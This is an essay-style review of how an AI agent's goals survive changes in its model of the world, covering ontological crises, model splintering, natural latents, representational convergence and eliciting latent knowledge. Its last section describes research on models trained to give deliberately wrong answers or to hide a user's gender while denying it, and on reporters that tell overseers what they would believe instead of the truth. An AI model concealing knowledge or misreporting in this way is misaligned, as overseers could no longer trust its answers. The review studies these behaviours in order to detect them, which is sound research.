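Colthurst (2013) thinks that even a good map can give the wrong utilities. Suppose a robot believes it is on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and assigns each position a utility equal to its number. It then learns that the line has a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99, with ten for each old one. If the map φ sends each new position to the old one that contained it, positions 40 to 49 all have a utility of 4. The robot then has no reason to move from 40 to 49, even though it always wanted to get to the far end. Colthurst would prefer utilities that rise smoothly along the line.

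A reply to Colthurst points out that de Blanc's φ uses probabilities, so the translated utility can change gradually. In the corridor, for example, if the robot had valued the four cells at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the best φ would give the five cells values of 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. But de Blanc's criterion doesn't require smooth utilities, because it doesn't depend on the goal.

Colthurst proposes giving the robot a probability distribution over utility functions that favours smooth, symmetrical and simple ones. The robot would pick the most likely function whose average over each group of new states equals the old utility. On the long line, this function could be x/10 − 0.45, which averages 4 over positions 40 to 49 and rises steadily. Colthurst calls the assumptions behind such a choice meta-preferences, and thinks mathematics can supply only some of them. For example, if a robot avoids risks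 with one resource and then discovers another, its makers have to decide how cautious it should be with the new one.

Colthurst also doubts that the agent would have to search for φ, since the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how the old one relates to it. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities. This is only partly true of the corridor. A robot that needs four moves instead of three to reach the right end has learned that there is an extra cell, but not which two cells it had been treating as one.

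### Two rooms that behave alike

The problem is harder if the right end of the corridor turns out to be two rooms (this example is not de Blanc's). A new floor plan shows that a swinging door sends the robot into room A or room B with equal probability. The sensor reads "right end" in both. "Move right" leaves the robot in the same room, and "move left" takes it back to the third cell.

De Blanc's method sends both rooms to the old fourth cell, so each gets a utility of 1. But suppose the makers wanted the robot at the right end because someone collects the parcels there, and that person visits only room A. No map that depends on structure alone could reflect this difference between the rooms. If we swap the names of the rooms, every entry in the new model's matrices stays the same, so a map that favoured room A would have the same error as its mirror image, which favoured room B.

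This doesn't affect what the robot does for now, since it can't choose a room or tell which one it is in. It will matter if somebody fits a sensor that can tell the rooms apart, because the robot will then have no reason to prefer the one where its parcels are collected. The makers could say which room they meant, or the robot could check which past deliveries succeeded. Both solutions rely on something besides structure, as theories of content must to explain why a photograph of Judy is not also a photograph of her identical twin.

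### Finding diamonds in a program

De Blanc could compare his two models because he had written them both. A learned model may be much harder to read. Soares illustrates this with an agent scored on how much diamond it creates, defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. AIXI models the world as a collection of programs that predict its percepts, so even with a goal that looks this precise, someone has to find the atoms in a program to score the agent. Soares calls this the ontology identification problem.

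*Ontology identification*, an article about the same goal, explains why AIXI's programs make this so hard. If AIXI has a webcam, we know what a program's outputs mean because they must match the webcam's signals, but nothing constrains how the program computes them. A successful program might simulate a large universe, find an intelligent civilisation in it, and have that civilisation work out what the webcam will show next. The program would then represent any diamonds in AIXI's surroundings only in the thoughts of the civilisation's scientists.

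Makers could instead require every hypothesis to represent atoms in the same way. For example, each carbon atom could be an item of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. A short program could then count the items of type 6 whose lists contain exactly four other items of type 6. This works until the agent learns that atoms have nuclei. A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and count those. According to the article, nobody has a formula for this step, which it calls utility rebinding.

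Nuclear physics also raises a new question, whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. Its chemistry suggests that it should count, but a maker who cared about weight might disagree. The article compares this with asking whether chimpanzees are persons. Once we describe minds by their parts, we have to decide how much to value a creature that has only some of the parts of a human mind.

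The article suggests several ways to make the search easier. If hypotheses were causal models, an agent might look in them for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. A program could search the model for the expected pattern, with each atom bound to four others of its kind, and run again whenever the model changed. The agent could also ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but after a large enough change it might no longer be able to identify the programmers in its model. All of these methods require the new model to have something like a category of diamonds, which depends on whether different learners arrive at similar categories.

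Real agents may meet this problem long before they discover any new physics. Instead of modelling an aeroplane atom by atom, a practical agent would reason about wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. It might also change how it represents diamonds just to save computation. Its goal would then have to carry over to the new representation, even though its beliefs about diamonds had not changed.

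### One category becomes several

The two rooms and the two kinds of carbon are examples of what Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering. A model splinters when an agent moves to a finer one, and a single situation in the old model corresponds to several in the new. Armstrong thinks many problems in AI safety have this form, because a method that seems safe in a simple model can become dangerously underdefined in a more general one. He recommends studying how to move safely from one imperfect model to another, regardless of what the perfect model might be.

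*The Specification Trap* (2025) describes a case in which the agent itself causes the change in ontology. It argues that any fixed encoding of values will fail to fit new situations created by the use of an AI system. Its example is the instruction to respect users' autonomy, written before anyone had to consider people whose consent an artificial companion had manipulated. It adds that retraining on new preferences won't help, because people express these in the old vocabulary. That seems too pessimistic, since people invent new words when they need them, and "manipulated consent" already describes the new case. Still, a system that kept applying the old instruction until then would have no reason to notice that anything was missing from it.

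### People and their own crises

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) begins with a robot that collects its owner's spare change. The robot's model of the world contains everyday objects such as coins and pets. When a prankster upgrades the model to modern particle physics, the utility function no longer receives the inputs it requires, and the robot crashes.

Dai thinks people could face the same problem. Our everyday models divide the world into oneself, other people and inanimate matter, and represent someone's pain as though it were a label attached to that person, but physics has no such labels. To be selfish, a person only has to treat one object in the model as special, whereas an agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of which particles made it up.

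Most people can still act on their values after learning physics. Dai thinks this is because they never really replace their old model of the world. They keep it, along with their values, and use physics only for particular purposes. He considers this rather clever, because nobody has to decide which movements of particles count as pain. But he doubts that it will still work if people can copy or merge their minds. Someone who believes in one vote per person, for example, would have to decide how many votes a thousand copies of one person should get.

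LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild a set of goals. Dai doubts that this is a clear example, because a model with people and matter but no gods is very similar to one that also includes a god, at least when we compare either with a world of particles. He is surely right about the models, but the believer's goals may still change a great deal. If someone's only goal was to obey God, removing God from the model removes the whole goal. So how much a model changes is a poor guide to how serious the crisis will be.

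One reply to Dai is that our values already apply to the physical world, because the world produces our mental model and the model produces our judgement of how good things are. But the model can be wrong. By this rule, a world in which someone convincingly fakes a friend's happiness is as good as one in which the friend is happy. The same objection applies to goals about percepts.

### Rescuing a utility function

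Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, a 2016 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default feel about the parts as we felt about the whole. Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth in the world for its own sake and learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He says that they still have everything they wanted and that heat has turned out to have parts, so they need not despair that there is no such thing as heat.

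Yudkowsky presents this as a rule about what we ought to value, since no discovery in physics could establish it. Someone who stopped caring about warmth would be as consistent as someone who came to care about moving particles, so he asks people who are still undecided what they would have thought if they had always known what heat was. They would probably have valued warmth without any anguish.

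The rule is harder to apply when an old category covered several things. If these people had valued the heat of both chilli peppers and fireplaces, they would learn that only the fireplace's heat involves fast-moving particles. By default they would still value both, but Yudkowsky allows that the discovery might reasonably change how they felt about one. In *Ontological Crises* (2018), Bayesian Investor complains that most examples have a fairly obvious solution, and the heat example supports this. The rule gives people a reason to keep their values after a discovery, but it doesn't determine which of the two rooms the robot should prefer.

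Yudkowsky also asks how much we should rescue. Suppose people had believed heat was a fluid called caloric and built a moral theory on its value. After learning that heat is the motion of particles, they could look for the nearest thing to a fluid, which might be electricity. It would be much more sensible to go back to the feeling that led them to the theory and connect it to that motion. An artificial agent may not be able to do this. The robot has a list of utilities and no earlier feeling to go back to, unless its makers have also given it a record of why they chose the list.

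### An agent that never changes its mind

A commenter in an online discussion objected that a properly specified agent would never have an ontological crisis. If the makers define its initial beliefs and its goal over the same set of possible worlds, the agent can only move probability between those worlds. It may become more and more confused, or find a complicated way to explain its observations in the old terms, but its goal still applies to every world it considers.

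A robot whose model allows only four-cell corridors shows how this would work. Suppose it also believes that its wheels slip one time in ten, when in fact they never slip and the corridor has five cells. It always needs exactly four moves to get from one end to the other. In its model, this requires one slip on the way, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 0.22. After ten such journeys, the probability of what it has seen is about one in four million under its model, but it has no other hypothesis to turn to. It keeps attributing the extra move to wheel slip, and it still stands at the right end, where its makers want it.

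The diamond agent would do much worse. *Ontology identification* describes a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest available explanation is a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent would then try to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. It would take our world for a simulation and, unlike Chalmers, give no value to the diamonds in it.

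The objection is correct about de Blanc's definition, because the atomic agent's goal never becomes undefined. But the makers still don't get their diamonds, and the agent has no internal sign that anything is wrong. The objector conceded that a goal written by human designers might no longer correspond to reality in the way they intended. De Blanc's own plan for practical use also comes close to the objection, because the makers would specify a family of ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. That moves the crisis to the design stage, where people can inspect the translations, but it helps only if the family includes the right ontology.

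An agent with a fixed set of hypotheses could at least watch for signs that none of them is adequate. *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent should extend its representation when it can still fit each part of its data separately but can no longer reasonably make those fits agree with one another. A single anomaly is not enough. The stubborn robot is in roughly this position, since one slip explains any single journey but not why there is exactly one slip every time. The method concerns theories, not goals, but such a warning would be a good time for the agent to stop and ask its makers what they meant.

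### Letting goals and models change together

In all these proposals, an agent has a model first and a goal defined over it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) reverses this order by describing a state representation as a way to separate the aspects of experience that matter to the agent's goal from those that don't. A robot whose only goal is to be at the right end might distinguish that end from everywhere else, and then discovering a fifth cell wouldn't change its categories. This may describe people and animals well, but it doesn't help makers who want to specify a goal about diamonds, because they would still need a way to specify what the agent should treat as relevant.

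*OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that learns unfamiliar games and keeps what it learns in one model. Part of the model lists, in ordinary language, the types of object in the game, how they seem to behave and what the goal might be. Another part is an executable program that the agent uses for planning. When the agent revises its list of objects, it can also revise its guesses about the goal. But the game sets that goal and rewards the agent for achieving it. A diamond maximiser would have no such reward to check its guesses against.

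The old goal might still serve as evidence about the right one. In *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), Abram Demski asks what we should learn from a simplified model that we know to be wrong, such as the picture of electrons circling a nucleus like planets. A powerful learner that treated the model's predictions as ordinary data would, given enough of them, learn to copy the model's errors. Demski suggests weaker updates, which might double the odds of a claim without making it certain, and a limit on the model's total influence on the learner.

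Suppose a learner starts with even odds on some claim about what its makers want, and the old model repeatedly supports the claim. The learner multiplies the odds by 2 the first time, then by the square root of 2, then by the fourth root, and so on. The odds never exceed four to one, or a probability of 80%, so evidence from the makers could still outweigh the old model's support. Demski says the formal details are unfinished and doesn't think the proposal solves the whole problem. The proposal would suit the robot with two rooms, which could treat its old utilities as strong evidence that the makers want it at the right end, but as no evidence about which room they meant.

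## Do different agents arrive at the same categories?

Whether an agent can keep a goal about diamonds when it adopts a new model of its world depends partly on how many ways there are to divide up that world and still predict it well. If every good predictor must use the same categories, the agent's makers can expect to find familiar ones even in a model that nobody designed. Otherwise, two agents might predict equally well without sharing any categories.

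### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give the clearest argument that agents must share some categories. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe. Each explains these observations using latent variables, which are quantities the agent doesn't observe. Alice's latent variables may be completely different from Bob's.

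Split the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part from seeing the other.
2. Redundancy: an agent can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container roughly meets both conditions. We can measure it from any fair-sized chunk of the gas, and once we know the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in a distant chunk.

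Wentworth and Lorell work through a coin example with numbers. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. She could use several latents to connect the two batches:

| Latent | Are the batches independent given it? | Can Carol recover it from either batch? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Yes, to within about 0.03 |
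| The more common result (the median) | No | Nearly always |
| The full record of the first batch | Yes | Only from the first batch |

Only the bias meets both conditions, and it does so approximately. The central theorem is that any latent meeting the mediation condition determines any latent meeting the redundancy condition. Roughly, any information that both batches reveal must have reached them through whatever connects them. Here the bias should determine the median, which is the more common result, and it does unless the coin is nearly fair. After seeing one batch, Carol has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's median, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

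Translation follows from this because Alice's latent, if natural, is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates, so his determines hers. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob could use the whole first batch as his latent, since the two batches are trivially independent given the first. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if it can be recovered from the first batch. Bob could also have used the second batch, so her latent must be recoverable from that too.

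The theorem assumes that the agents agree on the probabilities and on how to split the observations, and that Bob's latents explain the whole connection between the parts. It also covers only some categories. Suppose the corridor robot crosses its corridor on Monday and again on Tuesday. The corridor's length is a natural latent, because either day's record is enough to determine it. A patch of dust that someone swept up on Monday night is not, because it left no trace in Tuesday's record. So Alice has a guarantee that Bob's model contains the length, but not that it contains the dust. Even for the length, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and the agents still have to find it.

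### Plato's cave

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is common in practice, and part of their evidence is a comparison of neural networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to be recovering the reality that casts them.

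Huh and colleagues measured the similarity of two networks by comparing which inputs each network places close together. For example, if three of the ten photographs nearest to a photograph of a harbour are the same in both networks, that photograph scores 0.3. The average score over all photographs is the networks' alignment. The same method can compare a vision model with a language model if the vision model receives photographs and the language model receives their captions.

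Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also aligned more closely with vision models, but this alignment reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that certain learners converge in an idealised world where every event has exactly one image and exactly one description. These learners distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs, and the similarity they learn between observations a and b is, up to a constant,

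K(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)],

where P(a | b) is the probability of a near b. If seeing b makes a twice as likely as usual, K is log 2. Since images and descriptions match one to one, the probabilities are the same for both, and so are the learned similarities. Real photographs have many possible captions, however, and Huh and colleagues admit that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

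### Testing the hypothesis

Some of the measured similarity was due to chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider networks score higher on many measures even when they have nothing in common. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of photographs and captions to see how high the scores could go by chance, then corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and one measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near which, but not on how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian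 hypothesis.

The overlap between models' nearest neighbours may be less impressive than it seems, because it was measured in a small collection. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of photographs and captions, so a photograph's ten nearest neighbours were the nearest 1% of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matched its caption with captions about the same make. Two vision models, or two language models, kept much more of their agreement.

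An overlap of 0.008 is still far above the chance level of less than one in a million. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap remained stable whatever the collection's size. So the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Richer captions narrowed the gap, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues compare the models to animals in the work of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who thought each species lives in its own perceptual world, such as the tick's world of warmth or the bat's world of echoes.

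*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agreement is only local. It compared the shortest network of links that joins every item in a collection, and found that larger models agreed more on these links too. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, so strictly that a 1% mismatch cut a link's weight by nearly two thirds, less than 6% of the agreement remained.

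These studies conflict less than they appear to, because their measures differ in strength. Two models that agree on every distance must agree on every neighbour, but they can agree on every neighbour without agreeing on every distance. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues ranked the measures by strength and re-examined the results. About 88% of the links that You's models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this supposedly global measure mostly repeated a local one. The fall that Koepke and colleagues found came at least partly from comparing items at shorter distances. The correction that Gröger and colleagues applied may itself have removed the global trend, which kept its direction when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers. Whether models converge globally therefore remains open.

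Two models could agree perfectly on which items are neighbours and still divide them into different categories, just as two people can agree that orange lies between red and yellow but disagree about where red ends. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use Fodor's disjunction problem to argue that such agreement also wouldn't settle what the models' states are about. Two corridor robots that responded to a green coat in the same way would be perfectly aligned, whatever their registers were about.

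### Emeralds after 2050

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that agents with the same evidence can divide the world differently. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he defined a new colour word, "grue". Suppose we call a thing grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. Alice expects emeralds first examined from 2050 onwards to be green, while Bob expects them to be grue, and therefore blue.

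We need a date to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before 2050, and otherwise green) would need one to define "green". The date therefore doesn't show that "grue" is artificial. Goodman argued that we should rely on "green" because people have used it in far more predictions. That explains our preference, but an agent with a different history might have no reason to share it.

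Natural latents don't help, because the theorem applies only if Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities, and they assign different ones to the later emeralds. If Bob spoke in terms of grue but expected what Alice expects, his latents would translate into hers.

A preference for short programs helps more. If it takes 20 bits to specify the date, a Solomonoff inductor gives Bob's hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of Alice's. But this depends on which universal machine runs the programs. If the machine had "grue" and "bleen" among its basic instructions, Alice's hypothesis would be the longer one. Bob would discover his mistake in 2050, though he could then adopt a similar word with a later date. So evidence alone doesn't make learners converge. They also need similar starting assumptions, which is why Huh and colleagues' appeal to a shared preference for simplicity matters. Neural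 networks may well share this preference because people train most of them in similar ways, but it would be a property of the networks rather than of emeralds.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

W. V. Quine raised a different problem, which remains even when two agents expect exactly the same things. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "momentary stage of a rabbit". Whenever one of these is present, the others are too, so pointing can't show which one the speaker means. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to know which word means "the same". If the linguist translates that word differently, the speaker's answers can also fit an unusual translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that incompatible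 translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that there would be no fact about which manual was right.

Wentworth and Lorell present their work as a response to a related problem of Quine's, that models with very different internal structures can make the same predictions. Their theorem doesn't solve the rabbit problem, because it guarantees that the values of one agent's variable can be converted into the values of the other's, but not that the variables are about the same things. If Alice has a variable for whether a rabbit is present, and Bob has one for whether undetached rabbit parts are present, each variable determines the other, so the translation is perfect by the theorem's standard. Newman's objection to purely structural accounts of content arises for a similar reason.

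Engineers have an advantage over Quine's linguist because they can look inside a program. If a program creates one record for each rabbit and keeps it while the rabbit moves, it seems perverse to say that the record represents momentary stages of a rabbit. Quine could reinterpret the record too, but someone who only wants to predict what the program will do next can ignore the difference between the interpretations.

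### Does evolution favour true categories?

Quine didn't think people's categories were arbitrary. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), he suggested that creatures whose sense of similarity led them to bad predictions tended to die before reproducing. The psychologist Donald Hoffman draws nearly the opposite conclusion from evolution. His interface theory compares perception to a computer's desktop, where a blue icon helps someone use a file that isn't itself blue. He and his colleagues support the theory with evolutionary games, in which creatures that perceive only the value of things to them drive out creatures that perceive things accurately.

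Suppose pools of water contain 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of salt, all equally common, and a creature gains 3 points from drinking at a pool with 2 or 3 units but only 1 point from the others. It chooses between two random pools, and its senses can distinguish only two categories. If the categories are "little salt" (1 or 2) and "much salt" (3 or 4), each is worth 2 points on average, so choosing by category is no better than choosing at random. If they are "good" (2 or 3) and "bad" (1 or 4), at least one of the two pools is good three times in four, and the creature averages 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 points. Selection therefore favours a creature that senses "good" and "bad", although it can't tell which of two pools is saltier.

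This creature may not perceive anything falsely, since a pool it sees as good does contain 2 or 3 units. Its categories ignore the order of the amounts but still divide the pools by a real difference. Some critics also say Hoffman undermines his own evidence, because biologists learned about evolution through their senses. He replies that his argument needs only the mathematics of selection, which doesn't depend on what organisms are like.

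A more useful criticism is that real creatures have many goals. If this one also collects salt to preserve food, it needs to know which pool has more. It then needs both divisions, little or much and good or bad, which together distinguish all four amounts. In 2022, Marlene Berke and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations of this kind and found that the difference between useful and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals grew. This is close to Huh and colleagues' argument that the more tasks a system can do well, the fewer representations it could have. Hoffman's result is therefore mainly a warning about agents with narrow goals, such as the parcel robot.

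### Could a scheme be wholly alien?

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Donald Davidson argues that the idea of a set of categories with no connection to ours makes no sense. If he is right, even an agent with very strange goals or starting assumptions couldn't have such categories. He supposes that having a different conceptual scheme means having a language we can't translate. But we recognise something as a language only by working out what its speakers mean and believe, which requires assuming that they are right about most things by our standards. If we couldn't translate any of the noises someone made, we would have no reason to think they were a language.

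Davidson applies similar reasoning to partial failures. When a friend calls a passing ketch a yawl, we can conclude either that he has mistaken the boat or that he uses the word differently, and we choose whichever makes better sense of everything else he says. We can understand a disagreement only if we agree about much else. Davidson sees no clear line between a difference in concepts and a difference in opinion, so we can say neither that two people have different conceptual schemes nor that they share one.

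Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that our inability to understand something doesn't stop it from existing. People who never developed beyond the mental age of nine could not understand much of what other adults think, and there might be beings whose thoughts are beyond us in the same way.

Programs give a further reason for doubt, because we may be able to show that a state represents something before we can translate it. Suppose a pattern in a weather model always appears before a certain kind of storm, and altering it ruins the model's forecasts, but it matches no quantity that meteorologists measure. We would have good evidence that the model uses the pattern to track something in the atmosphere. Davidson could correctly answer that we still rely on agreement about storms and forecasts. His argument makes it unlikely that we would ever identify an agent whose categories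 were all alien, but an agent could still have many categories that we lack. Even this partial mismatch would cause trouble if it affected how the agent represents diamonds.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) treats translation as a practical problem for machine learning. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the video, the predictor must have somehow represented the swap or the tampering. So the makers add a reporter, a second program that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions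 such as "Is the diamond still there?"

They train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on them. The direct translator converts the predictor's model into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, for example, the translator checks whether the diamond is at a point inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. The two differ when the video would fool a person:

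| | Ordinary case | Undetectable tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond there? | Yes | No |
| Direct translator | "Yes" | "No" |
| Human simulator | "Yes" | "Yes" |

Nobody can add cases of undetectable tampering to the training data, because the people who label the data would get them wrong. If the labellers make any mistakes in the ordinary cases, training will favour the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes.

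Natural latents offer no guarantee here either. If two separate stretches of video each revealed whether the diamond was in the vault, its presence would meet the redundancy condition. But with undetectable tampering, the video is the same whether or not the diamond is there.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for solutions. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary, since the human simulator gives the same answer to every convincing video. The center's *ELK prize results* counters that the human simulator can treat the predictor's internal state as a random number and use it to choose one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary without being any more accurate.

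Experiments on real models have been more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in a question and to make systematic mistakes when the name Bob did. With Bob, for instance, a model would accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. They then trained probes only on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 75% when Bob's questions were also harder than the training questions. A detector of unusual activations ranked an untruthful case above a truthful one 95% of the time.

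Later experiments used models trained to conceal information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one to write replies suited to a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. Writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting it continue was the most effective way to reveal the secret. Activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, come closer to being reporters. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), they were better at finding such secrets than every other method of reading a model's internal states, although the secrets never appeared in the text given to the models.

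These results are good evidence that a model can keep track of a fact that its answers contradict, and that other programs can find it. But the facts were about sums and a user's gender, which people already have categories for and could check. In the vault example, people are less likely to have the right categories and would find the answers harder to check.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026) that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. An agent that gives the answers its evaluators would accept behaves the same way in training as an honest one. The theorem doesn't rule out a good chance of success, and it doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal states.

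Friedl and colleagues assume that every question names a variable in the model that describes the agent's environment. Even an honest agent has a further difficulty when its categories don't match the question. Suppose the corridor robot's learned model divides the corridor into three equal stretches, while its makers divide it into four equal cells. The robot is in the middle stretch, and they ask whether it is in the third cell. Half of that stretch lies in the second cell and half in the third, so the best answer the robot can give is that the chances are even.
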